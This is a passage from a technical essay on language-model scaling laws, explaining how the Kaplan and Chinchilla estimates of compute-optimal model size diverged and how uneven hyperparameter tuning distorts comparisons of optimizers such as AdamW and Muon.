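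Josephson also responds to Tom Davidson, who had argued that researchers can extrapolate from smaller experiments and that progress had not slowed even though very few runs happen at the largest scale. Josephson answers that a "small" experiment can now use hundreds of advanced chips, which is little beside a leading training run but far more than most researchers could afford a few years ago. If it takes experiments of that size to show which architecture's loss falls faster with compute, both Josephson and Davidson could be right, because a leading company could rank architectures without full-scale runs while a university group with a few chips could not.

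The LSTM comparison suggests that the university group could sometimes detect from small runs that two architectures' losses fall at different rates. Gundlach and colleagues ran their final experiments in three days on eight V100 chips, which Nvidia released in 2017, and could already see the Transformer's gain over the LSTM increasing with compute. But the two scaling exponents differed by 0.026. Two competent versions of the same architecture might differ by only 0.004 or 0.005, and over a tenfold range of compute that trend is hard to tell from noise. Nobody in this dispute has yet fitted slopes to small runs of several close contenders, published the predicted order, and then tested it by training them all with a thousand times the compute.

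## How model size and data should grow: the revision from Kaplan to Chinchilla

With a fixed compute budget, a developer can train a large model on few tokens or a smaller model on more. Because C ≈ 6ND, doubling the parameters halves the tokens. Developers find the best split at several small budgets, draw a line through the results on logarithmic axes and extend it to the target budget. The line corresponds to

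N_opt ∝ C^a and D_opt ∝ C^(1 − a)

where N_opt and D_opt are the parameters and tokens that give the lowest loss for compute C. The two best-known estimates of a disagree. In 2020 Kaplan and colleagues got 0.88 from their raw data, which they adjusted to 0.73. In 2022 Hoffmann and colleagues got about 0.50.

Given ten times the compute, a developer who followed the Kaplan paper's exponent of 0.73 would make the model 5.4 times as large and train it on 1.9 times as many tokens. With an exponent of 0.50, both would grow 3.2-fold. Most large models built in the two years after the Kaplan paper followed its advice. OpenAI's GPT-3 had 175 billion parameters, DeepMind's Gopher 280 billion and Megatron-Turing NLG 530 billion, yet each was trained on only 270 to 300 billion tokens.

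### What each law recommends at Chinchilla's budget

Kaplan and colleagues trained most of their models with the same batch size, 2¹⁹ tokens (about 524,000) per step. That is wasteful while the loss is still high, so they estimated how much compute each run would have needed with very small batches. The correction lowered the exponent from 0.88 to 0.73. In full, the two versions are

N_opt = 1.6 × 10⁹ × (C / 8.64 × 10¹⁹)^0.88

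N_opt = 1.3 × 10⁹ × (C / 8.64 × 10¹⁹)^0.73

Chinchilla, the model that Hoffmann and colleagues trained to test their own law, has 70 billion parameters and was trained on 1.4 trillion tokens. This took 5.88 × 10²³ FLOPs, about 6,800 times the 8.64 × 10¹⁹ in the formulas. For that budget, the adjusted law scales the parameter count by 6,800 to the power 0.73, or about 628, which gives 816 billion parameters. Dividing the budget by 6N then gives 120 billion tokens.

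| Law | Parameters | Tokens | Tokens per parameter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exponent 0.88 | 3.8 trillion | 26 billion | 0.007 |
| Exponent 0.73 | 816 billion | 120 billion | 0.15 |
| Exponent 0.73, practical batch size | 490 billion | 200 billion | 0.4 |
| Exponent 0.50 (Chinchilla) | 70 billion | 1.4 trillion | 20 |

The third row is probably the fairest reading of the 2020 advice. The adjusted law counts compute as if batches were very small. Training at the batch size Kaplan and colleagues recommend takes twice as much compute, so only half the budget should go into the formula. Hoffmann and colleagues seem to have read it this way too, since halving the budget reproduces the 4.68 billion parameters they attribute to the earlier law at 10²¹ FLOPs.

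On that reading, the two laws almost coincide at 10²⁰ FLOPs, where one gives a model size of about 870 million parameters and the other about 910 million. Each further tenfold increase in compute multiplies the ratio between the two sizes by 1.7. A developer could therefore test both sizes at 10²⁰ FLOPs, find no difference, and still choose a model size for the target run that is wrong by a factor of seven.

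The formula that Besiroglu and colleagues refitted gives a rough estimate of the wasted compute. At Chinchilla's compute budget, the split with 816 billion parameters has an excess loss of 0.219 nat, compared with 0.157 for Chinchilla's own split. With the best split, a developer could reach 0.219 using less than a sixth of that budget. The split with 490 billion parameters uses about 3.4 times as much compute as its loss requires, close to the 3.7-fold efficiency gain that Gundlach and colleagues attribute to the revision.

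### Chinchilla against larger models

Gopher was a good comparison for Chinchilla because it was trained with about the same compute, but had four times the parameters and used about a fifth of the tokens. On MMLU, a set of exam-like questions in 57 subjects, Chinchilla answered 67.6% correctly, Gopher 60.0% and GPT-3 43.9%. Chinchilla did better than Gopher in 51 of the subjects and worse in four. On BIG-bench, a varied collection of tasks, Chinchilla scored 65.1% and Gopher 54.4%. Chinchilla also beat Megatron-Turing NLG, a larger model trained with nearly 50% more compute by the 6ND estimate, on three of the four common-sense tests for which both had results.

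Chinchilla differed from Gopher in more than size and amount of training data, so the comparison wasn't a clean ablation. Hoffmann and colleagues used the AdamW optimizer instead of the older Adam, kept a more precise copy of the parameters during training, and slightly changed the tokenizer and data mixture. Their tests on smaller models show that the change of optimizer and the extra precision helped. Chinchilla was also trained on more text, which makes its training data more likely to include some of the test material, so Hoffmann and colleagues give less weight to its language-modelling scores.

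*Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* also reports a better-controlled comparison, between two models trained with 10²¹ FLOPs each. Both used the same batch size, peak learning rate and ratio of depth to width. One had 2.80 billion parameters, near the size the paper's own law recommended, and the other had 4.74 billion, near the size the 2020 law recommended. The smaller model had the lower final loss. Together with Chinchilla's large lead over Gopher, this is strong evidence that the 2020 law recommended models that were too big.

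### The first suspect: learning-rate decay

Hoffmann and colleagues suggested that the learning-rate schedule explained the discrepancy. Kaplan and colleagues had used one schedule for every run, with the rate falling slowly over about 130 billion tokens, and had measured losses partway through. A model stopped after 10 billion tokens on this schedule still has a high learning rate, so its loss is higher than if the rate had fallen to near zero by then. These measurements therefore made short training look worse than it is. At small budgets, where short runs matter most, this would favor small models trained for longer, so the best model size would seem to grow too steeply with budget.

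Hoffmann and colleagues had some evidence for this. When they made the schedule more than 25% longer than the run, the final loss was clearly worse. But if a bad schedule raises the loss of every model at a given budget by a similar amount, the best model size doesn't change, and they never showed that the schedule changed the exponent. Their paper also mentions that most of the earlier runs used much smaller models, many with fewer than 100 million parameters, which turned out to be the better lead.

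In *Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models*, Porian, Wortsman and colleagues (2024) tested the explanation with more than 900 training runs. They trained Transformers of 16 sizes, from 5 million to 901 million parameters, at budgets between 1.25 × 10¹⁶ and 2.56 × 10¹⁹ FLOPs. For each budget they found the size with the lowest loss, and they fitted a line through these best sizes. They started with the batch size, warmup and decay of the 2020 study, then made corrections one after another. They used two datasets: RefinedWeb, a large collection of filtered web pages, and OpenWebText2, which resembles the data used in 2020.

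| Setup | Exponent, RefinedWeb | Exponent, OpenWebText2 | Best tokens per parameter, RefinedWeb |
|---|---|---|---|
| Settings of the 2020 study | 0.835 | 0.864 | 8 to 1,536 |
| Last layer's compute counted | 0.706 | 0.699 | 9 to 232 |
| Warmup shortened | 0.602 | 0.603 | 7 to 50 |
| Decay matched to each budget | 0.571 | 0.574 | 10 to 39 |
| Batch size, learning rate and β₂ tuned, no decay | 0.497 | 0.518 | 14 to 16 |

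Matching the learning-rate decay to the budget changed the RefinedWeb exponent by only 0.03. In the last row, the learning rate stays constant after warmup, with no decay at all, and the exponent is still 0.497. So Porian and colleagues recovered the Chinchilla exponent without matching the decay to the budget, which Hoffmann and colleagues had thought essential.

Decay mattered so little because the original schedule barely changed the learning rate over these runs. The best run at each budget used at most 10 billion tokens, and by then a cosine schedule designed for 131 billion tokens has lowered the rate by less than 1.5%. Models of every size therefore trained at a nearly constant rate, which hurt them all in much the same way. Proper decay did lower the loss considerably, and by more at larger budgets, so it is still worth using.

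### The errors that did matter

The largest single change came from counting the compute of the last layer. This layer turns the model's internal list of numbers into a score for every token in the vocabulary, so it needs one parameter for each pairing of a number in the list with a token. Kaplan and colleagues had left out the embedding table, which seems reasonable at the input, where the model only looks up a row and does almost no arithmetic. But Porian and colleagues suggest that the 2020 models used the same table again in the last layer, where multiplying by it takes substantial compute, so leaving out the table also left out that compute.

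Leaving the last layer out of the parameter count hardly matters for a large model. That layer holds 8% of the parameters in the 901-million-parameter model of Porian and colleagues, but 93% in their smallest model, which is only 96 numbers wide and still needs scores for 50,432 tokens. The old method counts 0.33 million parameters in this smallest model instead of 5.2 million, and puts its training compute at about a sixteenth of the true value. Tiny models therefore appear to be the best choice at small compute budgets, and the fitted line of best model size against compute starts too low.

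Warmup also distorted the results. The 2020 schedule raised the learning rate over 3,000 steps, or 1.57 billion tokens, whatever the size of the model. With a budget of 1.25 × 10¹⁶ FLOPs, even the 5-million-parameter model can process only about 400 million tokens, so it would stop a quarter of the way through warmup. At slightly larger budgets, the best loss comes from a model small enough to finish warmup and train for a while afterwards, even if a larger one would have done better on a sensible schedule. Small budgets therefore seem to need more tokens and fewer parameters than they do. Once budgets are large enough for warmup to be a minor part of the run, the best measured model size catches up quickly, which makes the line relating model size to compute steeper.

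Porian and colleagues fixed the overlong warmup of small models by giving each model as many warmup tokens as it has parameters. They tested this rule on a model with 108 million parameters, trained on about 2.1 billion tokens. The loss was 3.532 with their rule, 3.528 with twice the warmup, and 3.586 with 16 times the warmup. The longest warmup, which raised the loss by more than 0.05 nat, is close to the fixed 1.57 billion tokens used in 2020. That many tokens would be about 0.1% of Chinchilla's training.

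The last correction was to tune the optimizer separately for each model size. With batches of 2¹⁹ tokens, a 5-million-parameter model that trains on 20 tokens per parameter gets only about 200 updates. Porian and colleagues cut its batch size by a factor of about 13, which allowed some 2,500 updates, and raised its peak learning rate from 0.003 to 0.013. They also had to change β₂, which controls how far back AdamW averages the size of past gradients to scale its updates. Gradients from small batches are noisy and need a longer average, so small batches had seemed to perform poorly until the search included larger values of β₂.

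The tuned settings for the 220-million-parameter model were nearly the same as the original ones, with the same batch size and β₂ and a learning rate of 0.0038 instead of 0.003. The fixed settings therefore suited a model of a few hundred million parameters, and suited smaller models less and less as size decreased. Using identical settings for every model unintentionally gave the larger ones an advantage.

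Another experiment by Porian and colleagues explains the 0.73. They kept the tuned optimizer settings but restored the long warmup and the omission of the last layer, and got an exponent of 0.717. The 2020 adjustment for batch size had apparently corrected most of the distortion from poor batch sizes. The other two errors remained, and they account for almost all of the gap between 0.73 and 0.50.

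The effect attributed to each correction depends on the order in which they are applied, but the difference is small for tuning. Tuning lowers the exponent by 0.105 from its value without decay when it comes last, as in the table, and by 0.118 when it comes first. A more serious concern is that all the tuning runs used the Chinchilla ratio of 20 tokens per parameter, which could have biased the result toward Chinchilla's exponent. Using the losses recorded during those runs, Porian and colleagues estimated that perfect tuning at other ratios would move the exponent by less than 0.032, and away from the 2020 value. The experiments stop at 901 million parameters, so they explain the 2020 result far better than they test the Chinchilla law at large budgets.

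### One formula with an embedding term

Pearce and Song (2024) studied the same question at the same time, mostly with algebra, in *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws*. They argue that the 2020 study went wrong mainly because it left out embedding parameters while using small models.

Their argument starts from how the parts of a Transformer grow. If d is the width of the model, each layer has about 12d² parameters. Developers usually add layers in proportion to width, so all the layers together grow as d³. The embedding table has one row of d numbers for each token in the vocabulary, so it grows only as d, which is the cube root of d³. If N now means the parameters without the embedding, then

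N_total = N + ωN^(1/3)

Pearce and Song fitted ω to the sizes of the Chinchilla models and got 47,491. They then put this total into the Chinchilla loss formula, while still measuring compute the 2020 way, without the embedding:

L = E + A/(N + ωN^(1/3))^α + B/(C/6N)^β

The best N for each C is where the derivative of this loss with respect to N is zero. Without the ω term, the answer is a power law with exponent β/(α + β), about 0.51 with the constants from Besiroglu and colleagues. With the ω term it is no longer a power law. Its slope g on logarithmic axes changes with size:

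1/g = 1 − (1/β) · (N^(2/3) + ω/9)/(N^(2/3) + ω/3) + ((1 + α)/β) · (N^(2/3) + ω/3)/(N^(2/3) + ω)

The table evaluates this for several model sizes.

| Parameters without embedding | Embedding's share of the total | Local exponent g |
|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 96% | 0.83 |
| 1 million | 83% | 0.96 |
| 10 million | 51% | 0.85 |
| 100 million | 18% | 0.61 |
| 1 billion | 5% | 0.54 |
| 10 billion | 1% | 0.52 |

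Growing a model from 1 million to 10 million parameters by the 2020 count, which excludes the embedding, increases its true total from 5.7 million to 20 million, or about 3.5-fold. The count without the embedding rises much faster than the total, so the exponent is high among small models. Pearce and Song simulated training curves for 20 models between 790 parameters and 1.58 billion, the range of the 2020 study, and fitted one straight line to the best of them. They got an exponent of 0.78, or 0.74 with the constants that Hoffmann and colleagues had published. A researcher could therefore report an exponent very near the 2020 study's 0.73 even if the Chinchilla law were exactly true and the measurements had no errors.

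Pearce and Song's analysis also partly explains why the two studies disagree about how fast loss falls with compute. The 2020 study reported a power law with an exponent of 0.057, whereas the Chinchilla formula implies 0.155 to 0.178 for the loss above E, the irreducible loss. When Pearce and Song left embedding parameters out of the count and E out of the fitted curve, their simulated data gave an exponent of 0.066 to 0.069, much closer to the 2020 figure.

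They also trained five very small models, with 0.8 to 4.6 million total parameters. Counting all the parameters gave an exponent of 0.49, and leaving out the embedding parameters gave 0.74. Using one learning rate for all five models, instead of the best rate for each, raised the exponent from 0.49 to 0.58. Matching the learning-rate decay to several training lengths, as Hoffmann and colleagues had done, gave 0.49, compared with 0.46 for a single length. If anything, this difference is the opposite of what Hoffmann's explanation predicts.

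Both 2024 papers find that learning-rate decay explains little of the discrepancy and that miscounting explains a large part of it. They disagree about whether miscounting explains nearly all of it. In the experiments of Porian and colleagues, correcting the count removes 0.13 of an excess of 0.34 in the exponent, and correcting the warmup and tuning removes most of the rest. Pearce and Song's algebra shows that miscounting could have produced the exponent of 0.73 by itself, but they never examined the warmup. The 2020 runs did have a warmup that was far too long for small models, and correcting it in real runs changes the exponent a lot. Pearce and Song's simulation also applies the Chinchilla formula to models of 790 parameters, when the smallest that Hoffmann and colleagues used for it had tens of millions. I would not rely on the formula for models that small. The experiments by Porian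 and colleagues also used about a thousand times as much compute as the five small models did.

More recently, Lourie and colleagues report that six ways of counting parameters all give reasonable scaling laws, and that tuning matters far more. This need not contradict either earlier paper, because Lourie and colleagues judge a law by how well it predicts loss. A formula can predict loss well under several ways of counting parameters and still imply a different split of the budget under each.

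### Mistakes in the Chinchilla analysis

Hoffmann and colleagues used three methods to estimate the exponent relating the best model size to compute. First, they found the run with the lowest loss at each of 1,500 compute levels, which gave 0.50. Second, they trained models of different sizes at nine fixed compute budgets and fitted a parabola to the losses at each budget to find the best size, which gave 0.49. Third, they fitted their loss formula to all the final losses and used its constants to calculate the best split of compute between model size and data, which gave 0.46.

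The small difference between 0.46 and 0.50 adds up over a long extrapolation. At Chinchilla's budget, the published formula gives about 41 billion parameters and 2.4 trillion tokens, or roughly 60 tokens per parameter (Besiroglu and colleagues put the figure at about 70). Chinchilla itself used 20, even though the formula had helped to justify the model.

Besiroglu and colleagues traced the discrepancy to the original fitting program, which stopped too early because it averaged the errors over the data points instead of adding them up. Hoffmann and colleagues confirmed this. The refit used 240 data points and gave an exponent of 0.513, with a standard error of about 0.02. Under its constants, the optimal split of Chinchilla's compute budget is 73 billion parameters and 1.34 trillion tokens. The Chinchilla paper had also rounded β from 0.2849 to 0.28, which inflates the data term by about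 13% at 100 billion tokens.

The published confidence interval, 0.454 to 0.455, was so narrow that it should have been a warning. Besiroglu and colleagues calculate that an interval that narrow would require about 600,000 training runs, and the study had fewer than 500. The fitting program had also stopped early on the resampled data, so the estimates stayed close to their starting values.

Fitting parabolas also introduces error, as Czech, Xu and colleagues (2026) show in *Problems with Chinchilla Approach 2*. Unless α and β are equal, the true curve of loss against model size is lopsided, so the lowest point of a fitted parabola misses the true minimum. With noise-free data generated from the published Chinchilla formula, the error is only about 4%, even when the models range from a sixteenth to 16 times the best size. The error is larger in real experiments, partly because the sizes tested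 aren't centered on the best one. For Meta's Llama 3, Czech and colleagues estimate that the method recommended about 60% too many tokens for the largest model.

That mistake would waste only 6.5% of the training compute, because loss changes slowly near the best split. Kaplan and colleagues similarly estimated in 2020 that a model between 0.6 and 2.2 times the best size needs at most 20% more compute. Developers can tolerate errors of this size, but at Chinchilla's budget the 2020 law misses the best model size by a factor of seven to twelve, far outside that range.

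### Later estimates of the best ratio

With an exponent of exactly 0.50, the best number of tokens per parameter is the same at every compute budget. Most recent work supports a roughly constant ratio, though not always 20. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) counted the Chinchilla models' parameters in three ways, and the ratio stayed near 20 in all three. *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* (2025) reports 10 to 12 tokens per parameter on two collections of web text, with no clear trend as compute grows. Data quality may partly explain the lower ratio, since Besiroglu and colleagues cite work by DeepSeek in which better data favored fewer tokens per parameter.

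The best ratio of training tokens to parameters also depends on the task. *Optimal Sparsity of Mixture-of-Experts Language Models for Reasoning Tasks* (2025) found that scores on tests of memorized knowledge kept improving as the ratio fell, while reasoning scores were highest near 20.

Two papers from 2026 analyze the same set of training runs, called Farseer, but come to different views of the Chinchilla law. *Neural Scaling Universality* (2026) finds that the best model size grows as the square root of compute, as in the Chinchilla law. Videau, Youbi-Idrissi and colleagues (2026), in *Skaling*, argue that the Chinchilla formula is wrong to treat the effects of model size and data as independent. They use the formula

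L = E + (A/N^α + B/D^β)^k

which becomes the Chinchilla formula when k is 1. Any other k lets the benefit of more data depend on the size of the model. On larger models and longer runs than those in the fit, this version usually predicted loss more accurately. Its recommended ratio of tokens to parameters also followed the measured one more closely. Extended to the budgets of leading models, that ratio differs from the Chinchilla formula's by a factor of 100. Such a gap between two formulas that both fit the small runs well is a good reason not to trust either one so far from the data.

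Many developers now deliberately depart from the compute-optimal ratio of tokens to parameters. A smaller model takes less compute to run, so it can be worth using extra compute to train it for longer. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) calls this deliberate overtraining. The 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model was trained on about 1,900 tokens per parameter, and Beam on about 1,000 for each parameter it uses on a given token. Czech and colleagues note that the largest models in a family often stay closer to the compute-optimal ratio.

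### Why the smallest models tilted the line

The errors behind the 2020 exponent all shrink as models grow. The last layer's share of the parameters falls from 93% to 8%, a fixed warmup becomes a small part of a longer run, and larger models are less sensitive to their optimizer settings. Porian and colleagues found that shortening the warmup and tuning the optimizer each lowered the loss by up to 0.5 nat at the smallest compute budgets, but made little difference at the largest.

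An error that makes the best model look too small only at small budgets pulls down one end of the line and steepens it, whereas an error of the same factor at every budget would shift the whole line down without changing its slope. With the 2020 settings on RefinedWeb, the best ratio fell from 1,536 tokens per parameter at the smallest budget to 8 at the largest, while the corrected ratio was about 15 throughout. At a fixed budget, model size varies as one over the square root of this ratio, so the chosen models were about ten times too small at the smallest budget and 1.4 times too large at the largest. Chinchilla's budget is 23,000 times the largest of these, and extrapolating that far with an extra 0.34 in the exponent multiplies the recommended size by a further 30.

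The quality of the fit did not reveal that the slope was wrong. The line with the wrong slope explained 99.9% of the variation in the best model sizes on RefinedWeb, and the corrected line explained 99.7%. The wrong slope's confidence interval, 0.82 to 0.85, was narrow and far from the true value. The curve of loss against compute also looked right, because two of the errors nearly canceled. Poor settings raised the loss of the small models, and leaving out the last layer understated their compute.

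Kaplan and colleagues recognized that their scaling laws had to break down at some point, because the laws for compute and data predicted incompatible losses beyond roughly 8.6 × 10²³ FLOPs, only 1.5 times Chinchilla's training budget. They warned that this point could be off by a factor of ten in either direction. They also wrote that they might have failed to tune an important hyperparameter and that they hadn't tried higher learning rates for short runs.

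A more direct check is to fit the line again without the smallest models. If their errors are affecting the slope, it will change. Hoffmann and colleagues did something similar with their own data, fitting separate lines to the lowest, middle and highest thirds of the compute range. The lines had different slopes, which suggested that the best models at very large compute budgets may be even smaller than the Chinchilla law recommends.

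## Unequal hyperparameter tuning: optimizers and the placement of normalization layers

The 2020 scaling study put its smaller models at a disadvantage by using the same optimizer settings at every size. The same mistake can distort a comparison between two optimizers or architectures at a single model size. Each has its own best settings, such as learning rate and batch size, so identical settings favor whichever one they suit better. The error is usually largest in small models, so it can shrink or start to favor the other candidate as models approach the size of the target run.

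Optimizers show the problem clearly because the same number can mean different things in two of them. An optimizer turns the *gradient*, which measures how the loss responds to a small change in each parameter, into an update. AdamW, the standard choice for about a decade, updates each parameter w by

w ← w − η·m/(√v + ε) − η·λ·w

Here η is the learning rate, m is a running average of the gradient, v is a running average of its square, and ε is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. The last term is *weight decay*, which shrinks every parameter slightly at each step, and λ sets its strength. Dividing by √v makes each parameter move by roughly η per step, whatever the size of its gradient.

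Muon, a newer optimizer, treats each layer's parameters as a matrix. It averages past gradients into a matrix M, which can be written as UΣVᵀ, where U and V contain directions and Σ contains their strengths. Muon drops Σ and updates the layer with UVᵀ, so weak directions count as much as strong ones. In a square layer 1,024 numbers wide, the typical entry of UVᵀ is 1/32. Unless the developer rescales the update, the same learning rate therefore moves each parameter about 32 times less under Muon than under AdamW.

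### How much speedup remains after tuning

Inventors of new optimizers have often reported that theirs trains 1.4 to 2 times as fast as AdamW. Wen and colleagues tested ten alternatives and found that many of these claims relied on a poorly tuned baseline. Several earlier comparisons used AdamW settings copied from GPT-3, including a peak learning rate of 0.0006. In a model with 100 million parameters, tuning the learning rate alone made AdamW up to twice as fast, as large a speedup as most inventors had claimed for their optimizers. For a model with 130 million parameters, Wen and colleagues report a best learning rate of 0.008, more than ten times the copied value.

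They trained models of 130 million, 300 million, 520 million and 1.2 billion parameters on one to eight times the Chinchilla ratio of 20 tokens per parameter. For the smaller models, they changed one setting at a time, kept any change that lowered the loss by more than 0.003, and stopped when no change did. In one search for AdamW, a longer warmup and a smaller batch lowered the loss from 3.298 to 3.263. For the 1.2-billion-parameter models, they extrapolated the best settings with a fitted formula. A full search for AdamW at that size lowered the loss by no more than 0.003 compared with the formula's settings.

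Wen and colleagues measured each optimizer's speedup by calculating how many tokens AdamW would need to match its loss at the same model size. No speedup exceeded 1.4. In models of up to 520 million parameters, the fastest optimizers were Muon, SOAP and Kron, which all use the matrix structure of the parameters. At 1.2 billion parameters, the speedup of Muon and SOAP fell to about 1.1, no better than that of NAdamW, a small modification of AdamW. This speedup brought no benefit on benchmarks, where Muon averaged 66.98% and AdamW 67.15% after the longest training runs. Scaling laws fitted to 16 runs predict that Muon would have a slightly higher loss than AdamW at 7 billion parameters and the Chinchilla ratio. That would be a rank reversal, but Wen and colleagues did not train a model of that size.

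Identical settings can also put a newer optimizer at a disadvantage. The best weight decay was about 0.1 for AdamW, 0.5 for Kron and 0.6 for Lion. A researcher who used the conventional 0.1 for all three would have concluded that Kron was no better than AdamW.

The winner also depended on how long the models trained. Muon was best at one to four times the Chinchilla ratio, but SOAP and Kron overtook it at eight times. Comparing unfinished runs is also unreliable, because the loss curves of two optimizers can cross several times while the learning rate decays. Some settings, such as a different weight decay, make the loss fall faster at first and then level off too early. Wen and colleagues therefore recommend comparing only finished runs.

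### A benchmark with different winners

Semenov, Pagliardini and Jaggi (2025), in *Benchmarking Optimizers for Large Language Model Pretraining*, also tuned each optimizer separately but got a different ranking. They trained about 2,900 models with up to 720 million parameters. AdEMAMix and MARS clearly performed best at the largest size. AdEMAMix adds a second, much slower average of past gradients to AdamW, and MARS reduces noise in the gradient. Wen and colleagues had found MARS slower than Muon and hadn't tested AdEMAMix.

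Wen and colleagues attribute most of the disagreement to batch size. Semenov and colleagues trained their smallest models mainly with batches of 16,000 or 131,000 tokens, while Wen and colleagues used at least 400,000. Gradients from small batches are noisy, so optimizers that average out noise should do especially well with them. But MARS doesn't fit this explanation well. Semenov and colleagues found that it did poorly with batches of 16,000 tokens and rose to second place with 262,000. It was also second at 720 million parameters with batches of a million tokens, well within the range that Wen and colleagues consider favorable to Muon.

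Differences in tuning are a better explanation. Wen and colleagues found that the best learning rates at 520 million parameters were mostly between 0.004 and 0.008. Semenov and colleagues used 0.001 to 0.002 for their largest models, partly carrying over settings from smaller ones. When they tested five learning rates at 124 million parameters, SOAP and their preferred version of Muon both did best at 0.002, the highest rate they tried. The optimum for these two may well be higher, in which case the benchmark understates their performance.

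Semenov and colleagues also found a case in which default settings decided the winner. SOAP's inventors had reported that it beat AdamW, but their training codebase used very low weight decay, a learning rate that fell only to 10% of its peak, and an extra penalty term in the loss. When Semenov and colleagues trained 583-million-parameter models with a weight decay of 0.1, a final learning rate of 1% of the peak, and no penalty term, AdamW beat SOAP.

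In another test, Lion and AdamW, each with a weight decay of 0.5, both beat AdamW with a weight decay of 0.1 in all but the longest runs. Anyone who had seen only Lion's result would have credited Lion with an improvement that came from the higher weight decay.

### Muon's shrinking gain and hyperparameter transfer

Wen and colleagues concluded that Muon's advantage fades as models grow. Qiu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Hyperparameter Transfer Enables Consistent Gains of Matrix-Preconditioned Optimizers Across Scales*, argue that such results come from scaling the settings incorrectly. They tuned each optimizer at 190 million parameters and calculated the settings for models of up to 1.4 billion. Muon, SOAP and the related optimizer Shampoo were about 1.4 times as efficient as AdamW at every size. When they instead left the learning rate and weight decay unchanged as the models grew,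 the gains quickly disappeared.

*Hyperparameter transfer* means calculating a large model's settings from those of a small one. The best-known method, *maximal update parametrization* or μP, chooses learning rates and initial parameter values so that a training step changes each layer's output by about the same amount at any width. In a layer of width d, each output is a sum over d inputs. AdamW moves every parameter by about the learning rate η, and the effects mostly add up, so the output changes by about η·d. To keep that change constant, η must fall in proportion to 1/d. Muon's update already limits the change in the output, so its learning rate for square hidden layers can stay the same. μP removes most of the search at the larger size, but each option still needs a thorough search at the small size, because poor settings transfer too. The theory also assumes extremely wide networks.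 At realistic widths, the best learning rate for SOAP and some versions of Shampoo still changed with width until Qiu and colleagues applied these optimizers to fixed-size blocks of each matrix. They advise further checks if the width grows more than tenfold.

μP also gave the wrong rule for weight decay. Each step removes a fraction η·λ of every parameter. In theory this fraction should stay constant as width grows, but Qiu and colleagues found that it should fall in proportion to 1/d for all the optimizers they tested. With AdamW, a developer who keeps λ fixed gets this automatically, because η is already falling. With Muon, η stays constant, so a fixed λ leaves the decay too strong, and the error grows with the model. A common habit that suits AdamW can therefore produce a shrinking gain for Muon.

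This may explain part of the decline that Wen and colleagues measured. As their models grew from 512 to 1,536 numbers wide, they retuned only Muon's learning rate, having judged that its other settings didn't need it. By the rule of Qiu and colleagues, the fraction of each weight that weight decay removes per step should have fallen to a third over that range. If the retuned learning rate fell enough, the error would be small. Wen and colleagues ran their full check at 1.2 billion parameters only for AdamW. Qiu and colleagues tried halving and doubling the learning rate and weight decay of their larger models, including those trained with Muon, and found no improvement. Their evidence is therefore better on this point, although they measured speedups only at the Chinchilla ratio, while Wen and colleagues measured their 1.1 speedup at eight times that ratio.

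A much smaller experiment shows that poor tuning can even reverse the trend in an optimizer's advantage as models grow. *Tune the Baseline First* (2026) tested a version of Muon that changes how weight decay works, in models that use 1.9 million to 15 million parameters per token. With shared settings, the new version appeared to reduce compute by a factor of 1.52. After separate tuning, the factor was 1.03. From the smallest to the largest model, the lead with shared settings shrank from 0.035 to 0.024 bits per byte, while the lead with tuned settings grew from 0.0036 to 0.0051.

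Other fits also conflict with the idea that Muon's gain shrinks. *Improving Neural Network Training by Decoupling the Magnitude and Direction* (2026) reports nearly identical exponents for AdamW and Muon, with AdamW needing 1.55 times as much compute as Muon. If the exponents are equal, the curves never cross. But this fit assumed that the irreducible loss E is zero, and fits of this kind can be fragile. When Volkova, Safaryan and colleagues (2026) fitted a separate Chinchilla formula to each of five optimizers in *Towards Robust Scaling Laws for Optimizers*, leaving out a single training configuration could change the constants greatly. One constant for AdamW was 4,966, with a standard deviation of 4,612.

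Volkova and colleagues got better predictions by giving all the optimizers the same scaling exponents and letting each one change only the effective amounts of parameters and data. When fitted to models with fewer than a billion parameters, this version more than halved the error in predicting losses at 1.5 billion. Under this fit, each token of training with Muon was worth 2.1 tokens with AdamW in one model family and 1.4 in another. However, sharing the exponents assumes that Muon's advantage hardly changes with scale, so the good fit is only weak evidence that the advantage doesn't shrink.

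### Muon in large models

Developers have since used Muon to train models hundreds of times larger than those in the benchmarks. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) lists DeepSeek-V4 and Moonshot AI's Kimi K2, which was trained on 15.5 trillion tokens without a sudden jump in loss. These runs show that Muon works at that scale, but neither company trained a full-size model with AdamW for comparison.

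The best direct comparison comes from Nvidia. In *SOAP, Muon, and Beyond*, Khona, Vavre and colleagues (2026) trained mixture-of-experts models with 30 and 72 billion parameters, of which 3 and 8 billion are active for each token, and an ordinary model with 8 billion parameters. Muon reached a lower training loss than AdamW. The 30-billion-parameter model was trained on 3 trillion tokens with the same batch size for both optimizers. It scored 82.5% on mathematics with Muon and 79.7% with AdamW, and 62.2% on coding with either. The 72-billion-parameter model was trained with batches twice as large for Muon as for AdamW. With Muon, it did better on coding (63.5% against 59.0%) but worse on mathematics (80.8% against 84.0%).

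Khona and colleagues rescaled Muon's updates to the typical size of AdamW's and used the same learning rate for both, rather than tuning each separately. The AdamW run at 30 billion parameters came from an existing Nvidia model, so its learning rate was presumably chosen for AdamW. If so, the comparison was biased against Muon, which makes Muon's lower loss more convincing. The batches of 25 million tokens or more were also far larger than those in the academic benchmarks, and AdamW gets worse when batches grow very large. These results therefore don't test the prediction by Wen and colleagues that AdamW would overtake Muon at 7 billion parameters with tuned batch sizes.

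Muon approximates UVᵀ by repeating a short matrix calculation, usually about five times, and this number may need to change with scale. *Spectral Scaling Laws of Muon* (2026) predicts that the approximation will become too inaccurate for some of the later layers in the largest models unless developers use more repetitions or better coefficients. Khona and colleagues used 16 repetitions.

Comparisons per token also leave out the time this matrix calculation takes. In *When Does Muon Actually Win?*, Akhtar, Nounou and colleagues (2026) trained language models of 18 and 34 million parameters on one GPU. Muon had the lower loss after the same amount of data, but AdamW's average loss was 3 to 7% lower for the same amount of time. Muon's optimizer step took up more than half of the training time, an unusually high share, because each batch had only 4,096 tokens. The calculation takes the same time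 for any batch size, so its share is much smaller with batches of millions of tokens. Small runs like these can therefore make Muon look slower than it would be in a large run.

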